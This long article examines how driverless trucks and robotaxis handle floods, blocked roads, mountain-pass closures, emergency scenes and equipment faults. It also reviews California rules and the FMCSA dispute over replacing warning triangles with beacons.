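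Stopping on the shoulder is also dangerous. In thick fog or dust, drivers tend to steer by the tail lights ahead of them, and some will follow a parked truck's lights off the road and into its trailer. Arizona's transport department therefore advises motorists who pull over in a dust storm to switch off all their lights, while federal rules require a truck stopped on the shoulder to use its hazard flashers. Both instructions are meant to prevent the same collision, and which one makes sense depends on how thick the dust is. FMCSA now allows driverless trucks to use warning beacons, which are easier to see than a warning triangle, but the added visibility helps only if drivers who see the beacons steer away.

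### Driverless cars on flooded roads

Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to handle water on the road, and these incidents are relevant to trucks because they show how weather limits fail in practice. In autumn 2025, a Waymo taxi in Scottsdale, Arizona, entered a flooded road with strong currents, and its passengers were stuck inside until rescuers came, according to the caption of Copper Courier's *Waymo drives into flash flood, trapping passengers inside* (2025).

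A better-documented case followed in San Antonio on 20 April 2026. Waymo described it in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. An empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that it might not be able to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. The flood swept it into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). It is not clear that better sensors would have prevented this, because the car had detected the water and its software treated slowing down as a sufficient response.

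Waymo recalled the driving systems of 3,791 vehicles over this fault. As an interim remedy, on the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This made the cars less likely to encounter water but did not improve their ability to judge it.

Stopping too readily for water also causes trouble. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) reports that earlier versions of the software made some cars stop in traffic over small puddles, and suggests that slowing without stopping was an over-correction. This is the outlet's guess, based partly on a video, rather than Waymo's explanation, but it is plausible because a puddle and a flood can look the same from above. Drivers often judge depth from the kerb, a half-covered signpost or the wheels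 of the car in front.

The new restrictions failed within a month. On 20 May more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta, much of it during rush hour, and streets flooded before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood advisory. Waymo used such alerts as one of several inputs. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that Rachael Knudsen, one of its videographers, got stuck three times on a single ride. The car first tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church car park. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. It then took the deeper right-hand lane under a bridge, although cars in the left-hand lane were getting through more easily.

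A human driver would probably have followed the other cars. Waymo had written the previous October that its software also draws inferences from other road users, but the Atlanta ride suggests that it did not do this reliably in floods. Waymo said that only one of its cars in the city needed recovery that day and that a handful of others were delayed for a while. It later paused service in six southern cities, in some of them because more rain was forecast.

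A similar failure occurred in San Francisco in November. Waymo had watched the forecast for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but did not stop the service until after 11 a.m. on 18 November, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). The mayor counted at least five cars immobilised on flooded streets. One had stopped in the lane with the shallowest water, blocking the best route for other traffic.

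Five days later Waymo stopped its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., before the next storm arrived. The forecast for rain and wind had eased by then, according to World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*, but the city still expected some of the highest tides on record, which can flood low streets even without rain. A limit based on rainfall would have missed that risk. Waymo and the city had discussed the forecast for days, so people made this decision, weighing several dangers together as a cautious driver would.

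A loaded truck is higher and far heavier than a taxi, so it can probably cross water in which a taxi would stall or float. But it blocks more of the road if it does stall, and it may be hundreds of miles from its terminal when the rain begins.

### A fixed limit or a driver's decision

A fixed weather limit has advantages over a driver's decision. Engineers can test it, and an inspector can check whether the truck obeyed it. It stays the same at the end of a long shift, even when the load is late. When the limit turns out to be wrong, a company can change it across the whole fleet within hours, as Waymo did after San Antonio, but it couldn't correct thousands of human drivers that quickly.

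A limit is set on something measurable that usually goes with danger, but either can occur without the other. Atlanta flooded before the alert, and Aurora's trucks lost working time in 2025 to rain that many human drivers could handle. A limit also treats similar cases very differently. If a truck must stop when visibility falls below 100 metres, it will keep going at 101 and pull over at 99, even if the next 500 metres of shoulder are soft mud and an exit lies just beyond. Engineers can add an exception for the exit, but they must then decide how close the exit has to be and in what traffic the exception applies. Because every truck in a fleet has the same limit, several trucks in the same fog bank may pull onto the same shoulder within minutes.

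A driver deciding case by case can consider facts that a fixed limit leaves out, such as an empty trailer or a drop in tire spray, but can also make mistakes that a limit would prevent. Many long-haul drivers are paid by the mile, so stopping costs them money. A driver who has crossed an icy bridge twenty times without an accident may conclude that it is safe, when those crossings were luck. Two good drivers can also make opposite decisions in the same storm, and it can be hard to establish afterwards why each decided as they did.

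The two methods suit different stages of a trip. Before departure, a cautious fixed limit works well because the truck is safe in the yard and an unnecessary refusal to leave only delays a delivery. On the road, there may be no safe option, and a single limit is not enough to determine whether stopping on the shoulder, taking the next exit or staying in the lane would be least dangerous.

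## What does it do when the road is blocked or a mountain pass is closed?

A wreck, a flagger or a closed gate can stop a truck even in good weather. When an obstacle fills the lane, the driver may have to break a traffic rule to get past it. When someone directs traffic by hand, the driver must decide whether to obey that person or the signs. When a road is closed, the driver knows what to obey but still has to choose whether to wait, turn back or take another route.

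### An obstacle that fills the lane

Suppose a delivery van has broken down on a two-lane road with a solid line down the middle. A truck driver coming up behind it slows, switches on the hazard lights and tries to work out whether the van will move. If its driver is standing on the verge with a phone, it probably won't. The trucker waits for a gap in oncoming traffic long enough to get 70 feet of truck out and back, then crosses the line. If the obstacle is a fallen branch, the trucker may drag it off the road.

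An ADS first has to decide whether it has met an obstacle or a queue. A van at the back of a queue that stretches round a bend looks much like a broken-down van. If the ADS mistakes the queue for a breakdown, the truck pulls into the oncoming lane beside a line of cars with no gap to pull back into. If it mistakes a broken-down van for the end of a queue, the truck waits behind a van that won't move. Hazard lights are weak evidence of a breakdown, because drivers also switch them on at the back of a sudden jam.

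Even if a truck's software calculates that a gap in oncoming traffic is long enough, the truck may use it only if the law allows. California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026 and opened its roads to automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The final text, the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, requires an automated driving system in driverless testing to comply with traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the vehicle's occupants or others.

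If the truck has stopped just beyond a bend, where the next car could run into it, crossing the line plainly makes people safer. On a straight road in daylight, the truck can wait reasonably safely, and the main reason to cross is to deliver the freight. On a strict reading of the rule, it would have to wait until the van moved, which few human drivers would do. A company could reply that drivers behind a stationary truck are tempted to overtake dangerously, so moving on is safer. The rule doesn't specify how large or how certain the gain in safety has to be.

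Companies have published little about how their trucks handle blocked roads. Texas requires commercial operators to file a plan that explains to police and fire crews how to deal with their vehicles, according to TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026). Under Kodiak's *First Responder Interaction Plan*, the truck changes lanes if practicable, or slows down, when a vehicle is parked on the shoulder. The plan doesn't cover a vehicle blocking the truck's own lane. If the truck is outside its operational design domain (ODD), it pulls over and waits for instructions from the company's command centre. A plan written for police officers need not describe every manoeuvre, so leaving out a blocked lane doesn't show that the truck would get stuck.

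California will collect some evidence on how driverless trucks handle blocked roads. Its DMV requires companies that test driverless vehicles to submit monthly reports of every "immobilization", meaning a stop in a live lane after which someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, in person or remotely. A truck that blocks a lane for twenty minutes and then continues on a remote worker's advice doesn't meet that definition, so the reports will miss some stops that other drivers notice.

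### A person waving traffic through

A flagger's "stop" and "slow" paddle is easy to interpret. A police officer at a crash may wave a truck through a red light or onto the wrong side of the road, and the officer's direction generally overrides the signal. A passer-by who runs up the road waving both arms has no such authority, but may be the only person who knows that a bridge has collapsed. A sensible driver would stop for the passer-by, but wouldn't let the same person wave them through a red light without checking that the way was clear.

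To follow a person directing traffic, an automated driving system (ADS) has to read the gesture and work out whom it is meant for, since an officer's raised palm may be meant for a car in the next lane. It also has to judge whether the person has the authority to direct traffic, because a thief could wear an orange vest to stop a truck carrying electronics. The truck may also be unable to do what the person wants. An officer who has been waving cars down a side street may wave a truck the same way out of habit, and a human driver would roll down the window and ask whether it will fit.

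The published demonstrations mostly concern an easier task, noticing a vehicle with flashing lights and pulling over. Work Truck's *Embark Completes Public Demonstration of Emergency Vehicle Interaction Capability* describes a stop staged by Embark, a developer that has since closed, as the first public traffic stop of an autonomous truck on a highway. Bot Auto, a Houston company, ran day and night sessions with Texas troopers on a closed course, according to CDLLife's *Texas troopers help teach self-driving semi trucks how to recognize emergency vehicles*. Gatik, which runs shorter freight routes, told Tech Brew (2025) that its trucks slow down when a first responder tries to pull them over. Aurora counts more than 800 road tests with first responders, including the police and fire departments of Frisco, Texas. A failure rate would be more informative than this count, which is a measure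 of effort.

Neither Kodiak's plan nor Bot Auto's *First Responder Interaction Plan* mentions hand signals. Both describe what happens when a vehicle with lights and a siren comes up from behind. Kodiak's truck switches on its flashers, moves to the right shoulder and stops, and the police then phone the command centre to resolve the matter. Bot Auto's truck pulls over, enters a minimal risk condition, ends its trip and does not restart.

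These procedures suit a traffic stop, but an ambulance often only needs to get past, and a human driver would pull over for a few seconds and carry on. If Bot Auto's plan is read literally, its truck would end the delivery every time this happened. Kodiak's truck could be left waiting for a phone call that the ambulance crew has no reason to make, although staff could presumably release it themselves. The software may well distinguish the two situations, but neither plan covers how.

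The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed 18 first responder interaction plans in February, for cars as well as trucks, but filing a plan doesn't mean that a company runs vehicles without a human operator on board. PlusAI's *First Responder Interaction Plan* relies on human operators to take control whenever the truck meets emergency responders, and Waabi, another truck developer, excludes driverless operation from its plan.

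California's rules partly avoid the need for the ADS to interpret gestures. When a truck with nobody aboard needs a detour, California DMV requires a remote assistant or remote driver to follow the directions of first responders and traffic-control staff. The ADS must still recognise that somebody is directing traffic and that it needs help. At vehicle inspections the ADS has to do more itself, and the company must describe how the ADS will recognise and respond to an inspector's directions. An inspection is easier for the ADS than a crash scene because it takes place at low speed in a marked area where everyone expects trucks to stop.

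### What happened when robotaxis met fire crews

The best-known record of driverless vehicles at emergency scenes concerns robotaxis. San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, documented 55 cases in 2023 in which they had interfered with emergency responses, according to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*. Cars stopped in front of fire stations, ran over hoses and froze at emergency scenes for up to half an hour. The count came from an official who opposed expanding the service, and it doesn't show how much harm each case caused. State regulators still approved unlimited service that August.

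In October 2023 another driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, then one of the city's robotaxi companies. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its sensors had not detected that she was underneath, so it then pulled over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

The instruction was reasonable for most crashes, since a car left in a live lane can cause another crash. Kodiak's plan contains a similar instruction. The truck is designed to slow and stop in a reasonable place, such as the shoulder or a nearby off-ramp, after a collision that doesn't disable it. A human driver would normally check that nobody was under the wheels before moving. The plan doesn't mention such a check, although the truck may do one.

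By 2026 California had changed its rules for emergency scenes, partly to implement a 2024 state law. Remote staff must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. An official can send a message declaring an area off limits, which gives the company two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid it. Police can issue the company a notice when one of its vehicles commits a moving violation. It is hard to say how much conditions on the street have improved, and a power cut in December 2025 again left robotaxis blocking San Francisco's roads.

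The new protections apply only partly to trucks. The DMV's press release describes the two-minute deadline as a duty on all makers of automated vehicles, but the testing rules list it among requirements for vehicles under 10,001 pounds, and the rules are the better guide to what a company must do during testing. Heavy trucks do need an emergency phone line that staff answer within 30 seconds. Even if the deadline applied to heavy trucks, a truck at 60 mph would cover two miles in two minutes, and on an interstate it might not have reached an exit.

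A stalled truck is also harder to clear away than a car. Nuro's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), which covers cars, says remote staff may move the vehicle if police ask. Kodiak's plan calls for a heavy-duty tow truck and warns responders never to push the vehicle off the road. Responders can immobilise the truck with an outside switch, but this doesn't clear the way for a fire engine stuck behind it.

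### Donner Pass in winter

Interstate 80 crosses the Sierra Nevada at Donner Pass, more than 7,000 feet up, between Sacramento and Reno. It is one of the main freight routes into northern California, and a blizzard closed it for a weekend in March 2024. Driverless fleets currently work far to the south, but they would face conditions like these if they expanded. No developer appears to have published an account of a truck crossing the pass under winter restrictions with no one in the cab.

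A rule to obey full closures is easy to write. The state transport department, Caltrans, publishes closures online, and operations staff can keep a truck from setting out. If the closure begins while the truck is already driving, the ADS needs to recognise a lowered gate, an electronic sign or a patrol car across the lanes. The online notice may be less current than the instructions of an officer on the road, so the truck has to obey whichever is stricter.

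Many restrictions leave the road open. In snow, California imposes chain controls at three levels. At the lower two, cars with suitable tyres or four-wheel drive may continue without chains, but heavy trucks generally need them. At the highest level every vehicle needs chains, and the authorities usually close the road before conditions get that bad. A truck with chains on must slow down, typically to 30 mph or less.

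Truckers usually fit their own snow chains, a cold job that can take half an hour, and remove them on the far side of the pass. A driverless truck needs somebody to do this for it. The company could station a crew at the foot of the pass, but the checkpoint moves up and down the mountain with the snow line, and chains wear and break quickly on bare tarmac. The company could also fit automatic chains, common on fire engines, which swing under the tyres at the flick of a switch. These work better in light snow than in deep, and the company would have to confirm that inspectors accept them for every axle that needs chains.

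Wind restrictions are more common further east. Wyoming sometimes closes stretches of Interstate 80 to light, high-sided vehicles, and staff can check the trailer's weight against the restriction before departure.

When the pass closes, a truck also needs somewhere to wait. Human drivers fill the truck stops and ramps around foothill towns such as Colfax, and those who arrive late have to turn back. Pulling onto the shoulder is the usual way to reach a minimal risk condition, but it is a poor choice in a snowstorm because a parked truck obstructs the ploughs and may soon be hidden by the snow they throw aside. A driverless truck has nobody aboard who needs to keep warm, so staff can hold it far from the mountain, provided they react before the nearer places fill up.

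### Which way round is legal

When officials close an interstate, they often send traffic along smaller roads, which may be illegal or impossible for a truck to use. Many mountain roads in California are closed to truck-and-trailer combinations longer than 65 feet, and many long-haul rigs exceed that. Trucks can also be too tall for the bridges. A standard trailer is 13 feet 6 inches tall and fits under a bridge with 13 feet 10 inches of clearance, but six inches of packed snow on the road would reduce the clearance to 13 feet 4 inches, which is two inches too low.

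California's DMV defined an "alternate route" in the draft rules it opened for comment in April 2025, and kept the definition in the final text. An alternate route is a temporary route that the highway patrol, Caltrans or local authorities set up in an emergency, and it exists only until the incident or closure ends. It may include roads that are normally illegal for trucks of a certain size. A "detour" is a designated route around a street closed for any purpose. The DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, published with the draft, acknowledges that either may lie outside a truck's ODD, in which case the truck may have to enter a minimal risk condition.

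The final rules are stricter than those for a human driver. If a detour conflicts with the legal limits on height, length or weight, the company must make sure the truck can park legally while someone assesses whether it can take that route lawfully and safely. Staff may not choose a detour using only a consumer map such as Google Maps, which omits truck restrictions. These precautions are sensible, but an officer clearing a motorway before a storm may be unwilling to wait for an assessment, and there may be no legal parking nearby.

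Companies must also explain in advance how their trucks will handle detours and closures. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the draft rules would have made them list every route and local road they planned to use, but the department dropped this requirement after companies objected that it would be too burdensome as fleets grew. The rules bar driverless trucks from carrying some of the hardest loads: oversize loads, bulk liquids that need a tanker licence and hazardous materials that need warning placards. Staff therefore never have to find a legal detour for a petrol tanker.

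Before a company may test heavy trucks without a driver, it must test them for 500,000 miles with a driver aboard, including at least 100,000 miles in California. This testing must include all the conditions the driverless trucks are meant to handle. A company that wanted to send driverless trucks over Donner Pass in snow would first have to test them there in snow with a driver aboard.

### Waiting with a load of lettuce

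Suppose a truck reaches the foothills just after the pass closes, and nobody knows when it will reopen. Crossing normally takes three hours and a legal detour takes 12, so the detour adds nine hours. Computer scientists have a standard rule for such choices: wait until the delay equals the extra time the alternative would take, then switch. Here the truck would wait nine hours before taking the detour. Its total delay would never be more than twice the shortest possible, and no other fixed waiting time gives a better guarantee.

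This rule does not work for perishable freight. If the truck is carrying lettuce worth $40,000 that the buyer will reject after 16 hours, waiting nine hours and then taking the 12-hour detour would get it there too late. The truck has to start the detour within four hours to be sure of arriving in time. If it waits longer, it will arrive in time only if the pass reopens by the thirteenth hour.

If going round costs an extra $1,000 in fuel and wear, staying makes financial sense only if the chance of losing the load is below 2.5%. If there is also a 10% chance that the same storm will close the other road, the expected cost of going round rises to $5,000, and staying makes financial sense if the chance of losing the load is below 12.5%. Software can do this sum easily, but estimating the two chances is difficult. A driver might ask a plough operator or listen to truckers coming the other way.

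A driverless truck could sometimes save a load that a human driver would lose. If a closed pass forced a truck carrying lettuce onto a 12-hour detour, a driver who had already driven for three hours that day could not legally finish the trip without a ten-hour rest, and the lettuce would spoil. A driverless truck needs no rest, but it can take the detour only if the company has already prepared that route. Kodiak's plan, for instance, limits its trucks to predetermined routes, with surface streets that the company has already tested.

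California also allows a driverless truck to use an alternate route only when it has to keep moving for safety, and not "for a commercial reason". A detour on roads that are always legal for the truck doesn't meet the definition of an alternate route, so a dispatcher could probably still choose one to save the lettuce. But if officers temporarily opened a normally forbidden mountain road to trucks, a human driver could take it to deliver the load on time, while the driverless truck would have to wait. It's unclear how the rule applies if the cargo is insulin that a hospital in Reno needs by morning, because delivering it is the carrier's business but could also protect somebody's life.

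## What happens when equipment fails and nobody is in the cab?

A loaded truck usually has 18 tyres, eight of them under the trailer. If one of those eight picks up a bolt on an interstate and starts to lose air, a human driver has to notice the leak, find somewhere to stop, warn other traffic, call for a new tyre and decide whether the truck is fit to go on. When the cab is empty, sensors and software do part of this work and people elsewhere do the rest, often much later.

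### Noticing the fault

Adam Wingfield, who has worked in trucking for more than 25 years, argues in FreightWaves' *Nobody Is Asking the Hard Questions* that experienced drivers often notice faults before the sensors do. He says they hear a tyre losing pressure, feel a brake pulling to one side and smell a failing electrical part before it triggers a fault code. He gives no measurements, and his claim is more convincing for some faults than for others.

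A burst front tyre pulls the steering to one side, so a driver cannot miss it. An ADS would detect the same pull from the extra steering force it needs to stay in lane. Most trailer tyres run in pairs, so when one goes flat the other takes its load, and a driver some 50 feet ahead in a closed cab may feel nothing until strips of tread fly off. A pressure sensor in the wheel can detect the leak sooner. If a tyre that normally holds 100 psi loses 1 psi a minute and sets off an alarm at 80 psi, the pressure takes another 20 minutes to fall to 60 psi. At 65 mph the truck could travel almost 22 miles in that time, enough to reach an exit on most interstates.

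Many trailers have no tyre-pressure sensors. American regulators require tyre-pressure monitoring in new cars but not in heavy trucks or trailers. Carriers own more trailers than tractors and swap them constantly. The standard cable between the two carries power for the lights and a warning from the anti-lock brakes, but little else. A tractor with backup steering and brakes can therefore be pulling a trailer about which the automated driving system has almost no data.

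The ADS can infer some trailer faults from the tractor. A dragging brake makes the engine work harder, and an air leak makes the compressor run more often. A load that has slid to one side makes the trailer lean in bends, though on a straight interstate the lean may not show until the exit ramp. A driver may smell a hot brake long before any of these signs is clear. A temperature sensor at the wheel could detect the heat instead, if the trailer's owner had paid for one.

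Backup systems can fail unnoticed. A backup brake controller, for example, may stop working months before anyone needs it. Suppose it fails silently once in 100,000 hours of driving on average. The chance that it is already dead when the main brakes fail is about 1 in 20,000 if the company tests it every 10 hours, but about 1 in 67 if the company tests it only once a year, after 3,000 hours. Software can check much of the electronics at every start, but Wingfield notes that thorough tests need specialised technicians, and that most of the routes developers want to open have no workshops for such tests yet.

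### Inspecting the truck before departure

Federal rules require drivers to satisfy themselves before setting out that the brakes, tyres, lights and coupling are in good order. Most drivers walk round the truck with a torch, thump the tyres and listen for leaking air. They have a personal interest in doing this properly because they are about to ride in the truck.

At a driverless terminal, a technician inspects the truck instead of a driver. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which represents the officials who inspect trucks at the roadside, has drawn up a stricter inspection for driverless trucks. Specially trained staff examine the truck before departure and must fix any defect they find. A technician in a well-lit yard can probably find more defects than a tired driver at dawn, but an inspection covers only the truck's condition on departure. The brakes on Alphonse Maddin's trailer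 froze during a ten-minute stop, hours after any inspection in the yard.

Drivers must also check that the cargo is secure during the trip, within the first 50 miles and then at least every 150 miles or three hours. On Aurora's 1,000-mile route between Fort Worth and Phoenix, that would mean seven checks. The rule exempts sealed trailers that the driver may not open, which probably covers a good deal of driverless freight. But when an open trailer carries steel pipe, the straps work loose as the load settles, and somebody has to tighten them. A company could send a crew to meet the truck or fit sensors that measure the tension in each strap, but most carriers would find it easier to give that load to a human driver.

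### Choosing where to stop

Once the leak sets off an alarm, the truck needs a place to stop. Under a federal regulation, 49 CFR 396.7, a truck with a dangerous fault may continue only to the nearest place where it can be repaired safely, and only if continuing is less hazardous to the public than staying put. The driver has to judge which is less hazardous, and the regulation includes no distances or speeds to guide that decision.

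Most drivers with one flat trailer tyre would slow down and continue to an exit two miles ahead. The flat tyre might shed its tread into the path of a car, and friction might set it alight, so the driver would watch the mirrors and pull over at the first sign of smoke. If a front tyre burst, the same driver would stop as soon as the truck was under control.

The danger of changing a tyre at the roadside also depends on which side of the truck it is on. The right-hand shoulder of an interstate is normally at least 10 feet wide and a truck is 8.5 feet wide, so a truck parked at the outer edge of a 10-foot shoulder has about 18 inches between its left side and the traffic. Someone changing a left-hand tyre there would have to kneel in or beside the live lane, while someone changing a right-hand tyre would have the trailer between them and the traffic.

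An ADS can take all this into account if it has a map of exits and shoulders and a sensor that identifies the tyre. Its engineers have to decide in advance which faults allow the truck to finish the trip, which send it to the next exit and which require it to stop at once. That works for a known fault, but a vibration from the rear could mean a flat tyre, a loose wheel or a rough road. A human driver who isn't sure can pull over, look, and be moving again in five minutes. Pulling over gives an ADS no new information, so its engineers must choose between letting trucks drive on with an unexplained vibration and stranding some because of a rough road.

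Some faults force a truck to stop wherever it is. Air pressure holds a trailer's emergency brakes off, and if an air hose bursts and the pressure is lost, powerful springs clamp them on. The tractor's backup brake computers cannot help, because only air pressure can release the springs.

### Warning other traffic

A truck stopped on a highway at night needs to be visible to approaching drivers. Under 49 CFR 392.22(b), the truck's driver must put out three reflective triangles, or burning flares, within ten minutes. Press accounts differ on where to place them, partly because the correct distances depend on the type of road. On a divided or one-way highway, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires one device within 10 feet of the truck's rear on the traffic side, and the others 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. Land Line quotes the general rule, which applies on two-way roads and puts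 the devices about 10 feet from the truck, 100 feet behind it and 100 feet in front. Wingfield's figures of 100, 200 and 300 feet match neither rule.

If a bend, hilltop or other obstruction within 500 feet hides the truck, the driver must place a warning device 100 to 500 feet away in that direction, according to J. J. Keller's *Emergency signals; stopped commercial motor vehicles*. Even here the driver needs some judgement, because they have to stand on the road and work out where an approaching motorist will first look.

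Aurora and Waymo, which was then developing trucks as well as taxis, asked for a five-year exemption so that they could use flashing amber lights, mounted high on the cab, instead of triangles. FMCSA (2023) opened the request to public comment. Of the 51 comments it received, 25 were broadly in favour, 25 raised concerns and one was neutral. The agency denied the request in December 2024 and gave its reasons in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024).

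The law allows an exemption only if it would probably keep the roads at least as safe as the ordinary rule. The companies relied on two studies from 2022. For Waymo, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had 48 people drive round a closed track, half by day and half by night. They passed a truck stopped on the shoulder, in the lane ahead or on the shoulder after a curve. Participants preferred the beacons overall, but of the ten who said which device better signalled a stopped truck, eight chose triangles. By day at the curve, nine of 12 drivers noticed and recognised the truck when it was marked with beacons, compared with all 12 when it was marked with triangles.

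FMCSA described the result at the curve as significantly worse for beacons, but three misses are too few to support that. If the two devices were equally good and the misses fell at random among the 24 drivers, all three would land in the beacon group about one time in nine. The study was too small to show either that beacons were worse or that they were as good.

For its study, Aurora parked a truck on the right shoulder of Interstate 45 in Texas and used the truck's own sensors to record whether more than 7,000 vehicles in ordinary traffic slowed or moved over. Staff tested each device for eight minutes in each of eight settings: on a straight road, a left curve, a right curve and beyond the crest of a hill, by day and again by night. The beacons were therefore lit for only about 64 minutes in total. They drew slightly more responses than the triangles overall but fewer in five of the eight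 settings. If the two devices worked equally well, chance alone would produce a split at least that unfavourable to the beacons more than a third of the time, so this result doesn't settle the matter either.

The most damaging criticism of both studies is that neither included a truck with no warning device, so neither could separate the effect of the beacons from the effect of a large parked truck with its hazard lights on. If motorists were moving over for the truck itself, triangles and beacons would score the same even if neither had any effect.

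FMCSA also objected that the curves seemed gentle, that neither report described the weather, and that people had apparently switched on the beacons by hand, which provided no evidence about automated trucks. The companies had asked for permission to use "any configuration of similar effectiveness", and for every operator in the country to be allowed to do the same. The agency could hardly monitor these lights, because the application had not fully described them and the agency could not identify the trucks' owners.

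### From denial to exemption

In January 2025, Aurora sued the Department of Transportation, FMCSA and the heads of both, according to CDLLife's *Aurora granted exemption from reflective triangles for autonomous trucks*. Land Line's *Aurora says DOT has approved its warning device exemption* (2025) quotes the company's argument that the denial would hold back the industry "for no valid or lawful reason". No court ruled on this argument. In October 2025, FMCSA granted a three-month waiver, and Aurora's *An update on warning beacons* announced that the company would drop the case.

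The waiver was much more specific than the original request. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) required the lights to be at least 100 inches above the ground, with one on each side facing backwards and at least one facing forwards. They had to flash at a different rate from the hazard lights and draw on more than one power source. Trucks had to stay mainly on interstates and could not carry hazardous materials, pull double or triple trailers or haul tanks. Other carriers could join by certifying that they met the conditions, as Kodiak did. FMCSA renewed the waiver every three months until October 2026.

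Aurora applied for a new five-year exemption in the spring of 2026 and reported on its first three months under the waiver. According to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), 34 trucks travelled more than 500,000 miles, and their beacons were lit for a total of nearly 10 hours. Aurora knew of no malfunctions, and none of its trucks was in a collision while stopped with the beacons on. The company submitted the same two studies from 2022 as evidence about motorists.

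Ten hours of observation is enough to show that the lights usually come on, which the earlier studies had not tested with an automated truck. It shows almost nothing about how often motorists hit a truck that uses them. When an event has not occurred during a period of observation, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is about three divided by the time observed. For 10 hours without a crash, that is 0.3 crashes an hour, or one for every three hours and 20 minutes of lit time. A warning device with a crash rate that high would not have stayed in use, so the result rules out only rates that were already implausible.

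To show that crashes happen less than once in every 10,000 hours with beacons lit, companies would need about 30,000 of those hours without a crash. The 34 trucks would take roughly 750 years to accumulate that many at the rate of those three months. A fleet of 2,000 would take almost 13 years, which is longer than the exemption lasts. Researchers could learn more quickly by recording near misses and how far from the truck each car moves over when the truck uses triangles, beacons or neither.

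The mileage is less informative than it looks, because a truck uses its beacons only when it stops. If each stop lasted 45 minutes, Wingfield's guess at how long a support crew might take, 10 hours would amount to about 13 stops. Wingfield also puts Aurora's total driverless mileage at 250,000, so a human driver must have supervised at least half of the trial's miles.

FMCSA granted the exemption on 7 October 2026. The beacons must now come on within five minutes, half the time the waiver allowed, and the hazard lights must stay on as well. Carriers must report relevant crashes within five days and file annual reports, according to The Trucker's *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (2026). Five minutes is still longer than an ADS should need, since it can turn on a lamp before the truck has stopped, while a human driver needs time to find the triangles and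 walk 200 feet up the road.

### Bends, overturned trucks and dead batteries

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents small trucking businesses and self-employed drivers, opposed the exemption throughout. Its technical objections deserve an answer, even though its members have jobs to protect.

OOIDA's best argument is about bends in the road. In comments quoted in Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026), it pointed to the rule that lets a driver put a triangle up to 500 feet from a truck that is hidden from view. Michael Eaton, a trucker, made the same point, writing that triangles matter more for giving warning at a distance than for being visible. On a country road where a bend hides everything more than 250 feet ahead, a motorist at 55 mph would see a triangle placed 500 feet behind the truck about nine seconds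 before reaching the truck. A beacon on the cab, some 60 feet beyond the trailer's rear, would come into view less than two and a half seconds before the motorist reached the trailer. A car needs about 260 feet to stop from 55 mph on a dry road, so the motorist would have plenty of room to stop with the triangle but too little with only the beacon.

Interstates rarely bend that sharply, so the calculation matters less on the roads where driverless trucks mainly run. On a long straight, a bright light that comes on at once may well be better than a triangle set out ten minutes later. The light also saves a driver from a dangerous walk along the shoulder, but that benefit doesn't apply when nobody is aboard.

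OOIDA also asked what would happen if the truck lay on its side, where the ground might cover one light and the others might point at the sky. FMCSA replied that triangles also fall over, that drivers sometimes put them in the wrong place, and that a driver hurt in the crash may not put them out at all. It added that it had "no data suggesting" that beacons fail more often than triangles do. The comparison is reasonable, since a driver in an overturned cab is unlikely to put out triangles. But a lack of data is a weak reason to grant an exemption, which by law depends on whether the new device will probably be as safe. In 2024 the agency had counted the same lack of data against the applicants.

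The dispute over power is easier to settle. OOIDA complained in 2023 that the companies had described no backup if the lights stopped working, according to Land Line's *Driverless trucks seek exemption to avoid regulatory roadblock* (2026). The waiver later required two power sources, which covers a dead battery or a broken cable but not a fire or crash that destroys both. A triangle would still work in that case because it needs no power. A support crew can put out triangles when it arrives, so this weakness matters mainly before then.

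Kostas Giannoulias, a commercial van driver who sometimes works in the same region as Aurora's trucks, asked a federal appeals court in September 2026 to suspend the waivers. FMCSA answered that his fear of hitting a stopped truck was too speculative to give him the right to sue. The court refused his request on 5 October. Giannoulias tried again the same day and said that an Aurora employee had given him internal documents about the company's operations. Aurora then asked the court to seal those documents.

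### Repairing the tyre and driving on

The empty cab makes little difference to replacing a truck tyre on the shoulder, because most long-haul drivers call a repair service rather than change one alone at night. The operations centre can make the same call and send the tyre size and the truck's position.

Having nobody in the cab matters more when the fault is small. A driver can push a loose air hose back into its coupling, tie up a hanging mudguard or knock ice off a lamp in a minute or two, while a driverless truck has to wait for someone to come and do it. If a company keeps crews only at the ends of a 600-mile route, a breakdown in the middle is 300 miles from help, or five hours at 60 mph. Local contractors could arrive much sooner, but they would need to know how to work safely round a truck that can start by itself.

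A driver waiting for the repairer also looks for other damage. Flying tread can cut an air line or smash a light. The tyre paired with a flat one has been carrying double its normal load, so it may be close to failure even if its pressure is normal. A repairer who has come to change one tyre may not check the rest of the vehicle unless the company asks for a full inspection and photographs.

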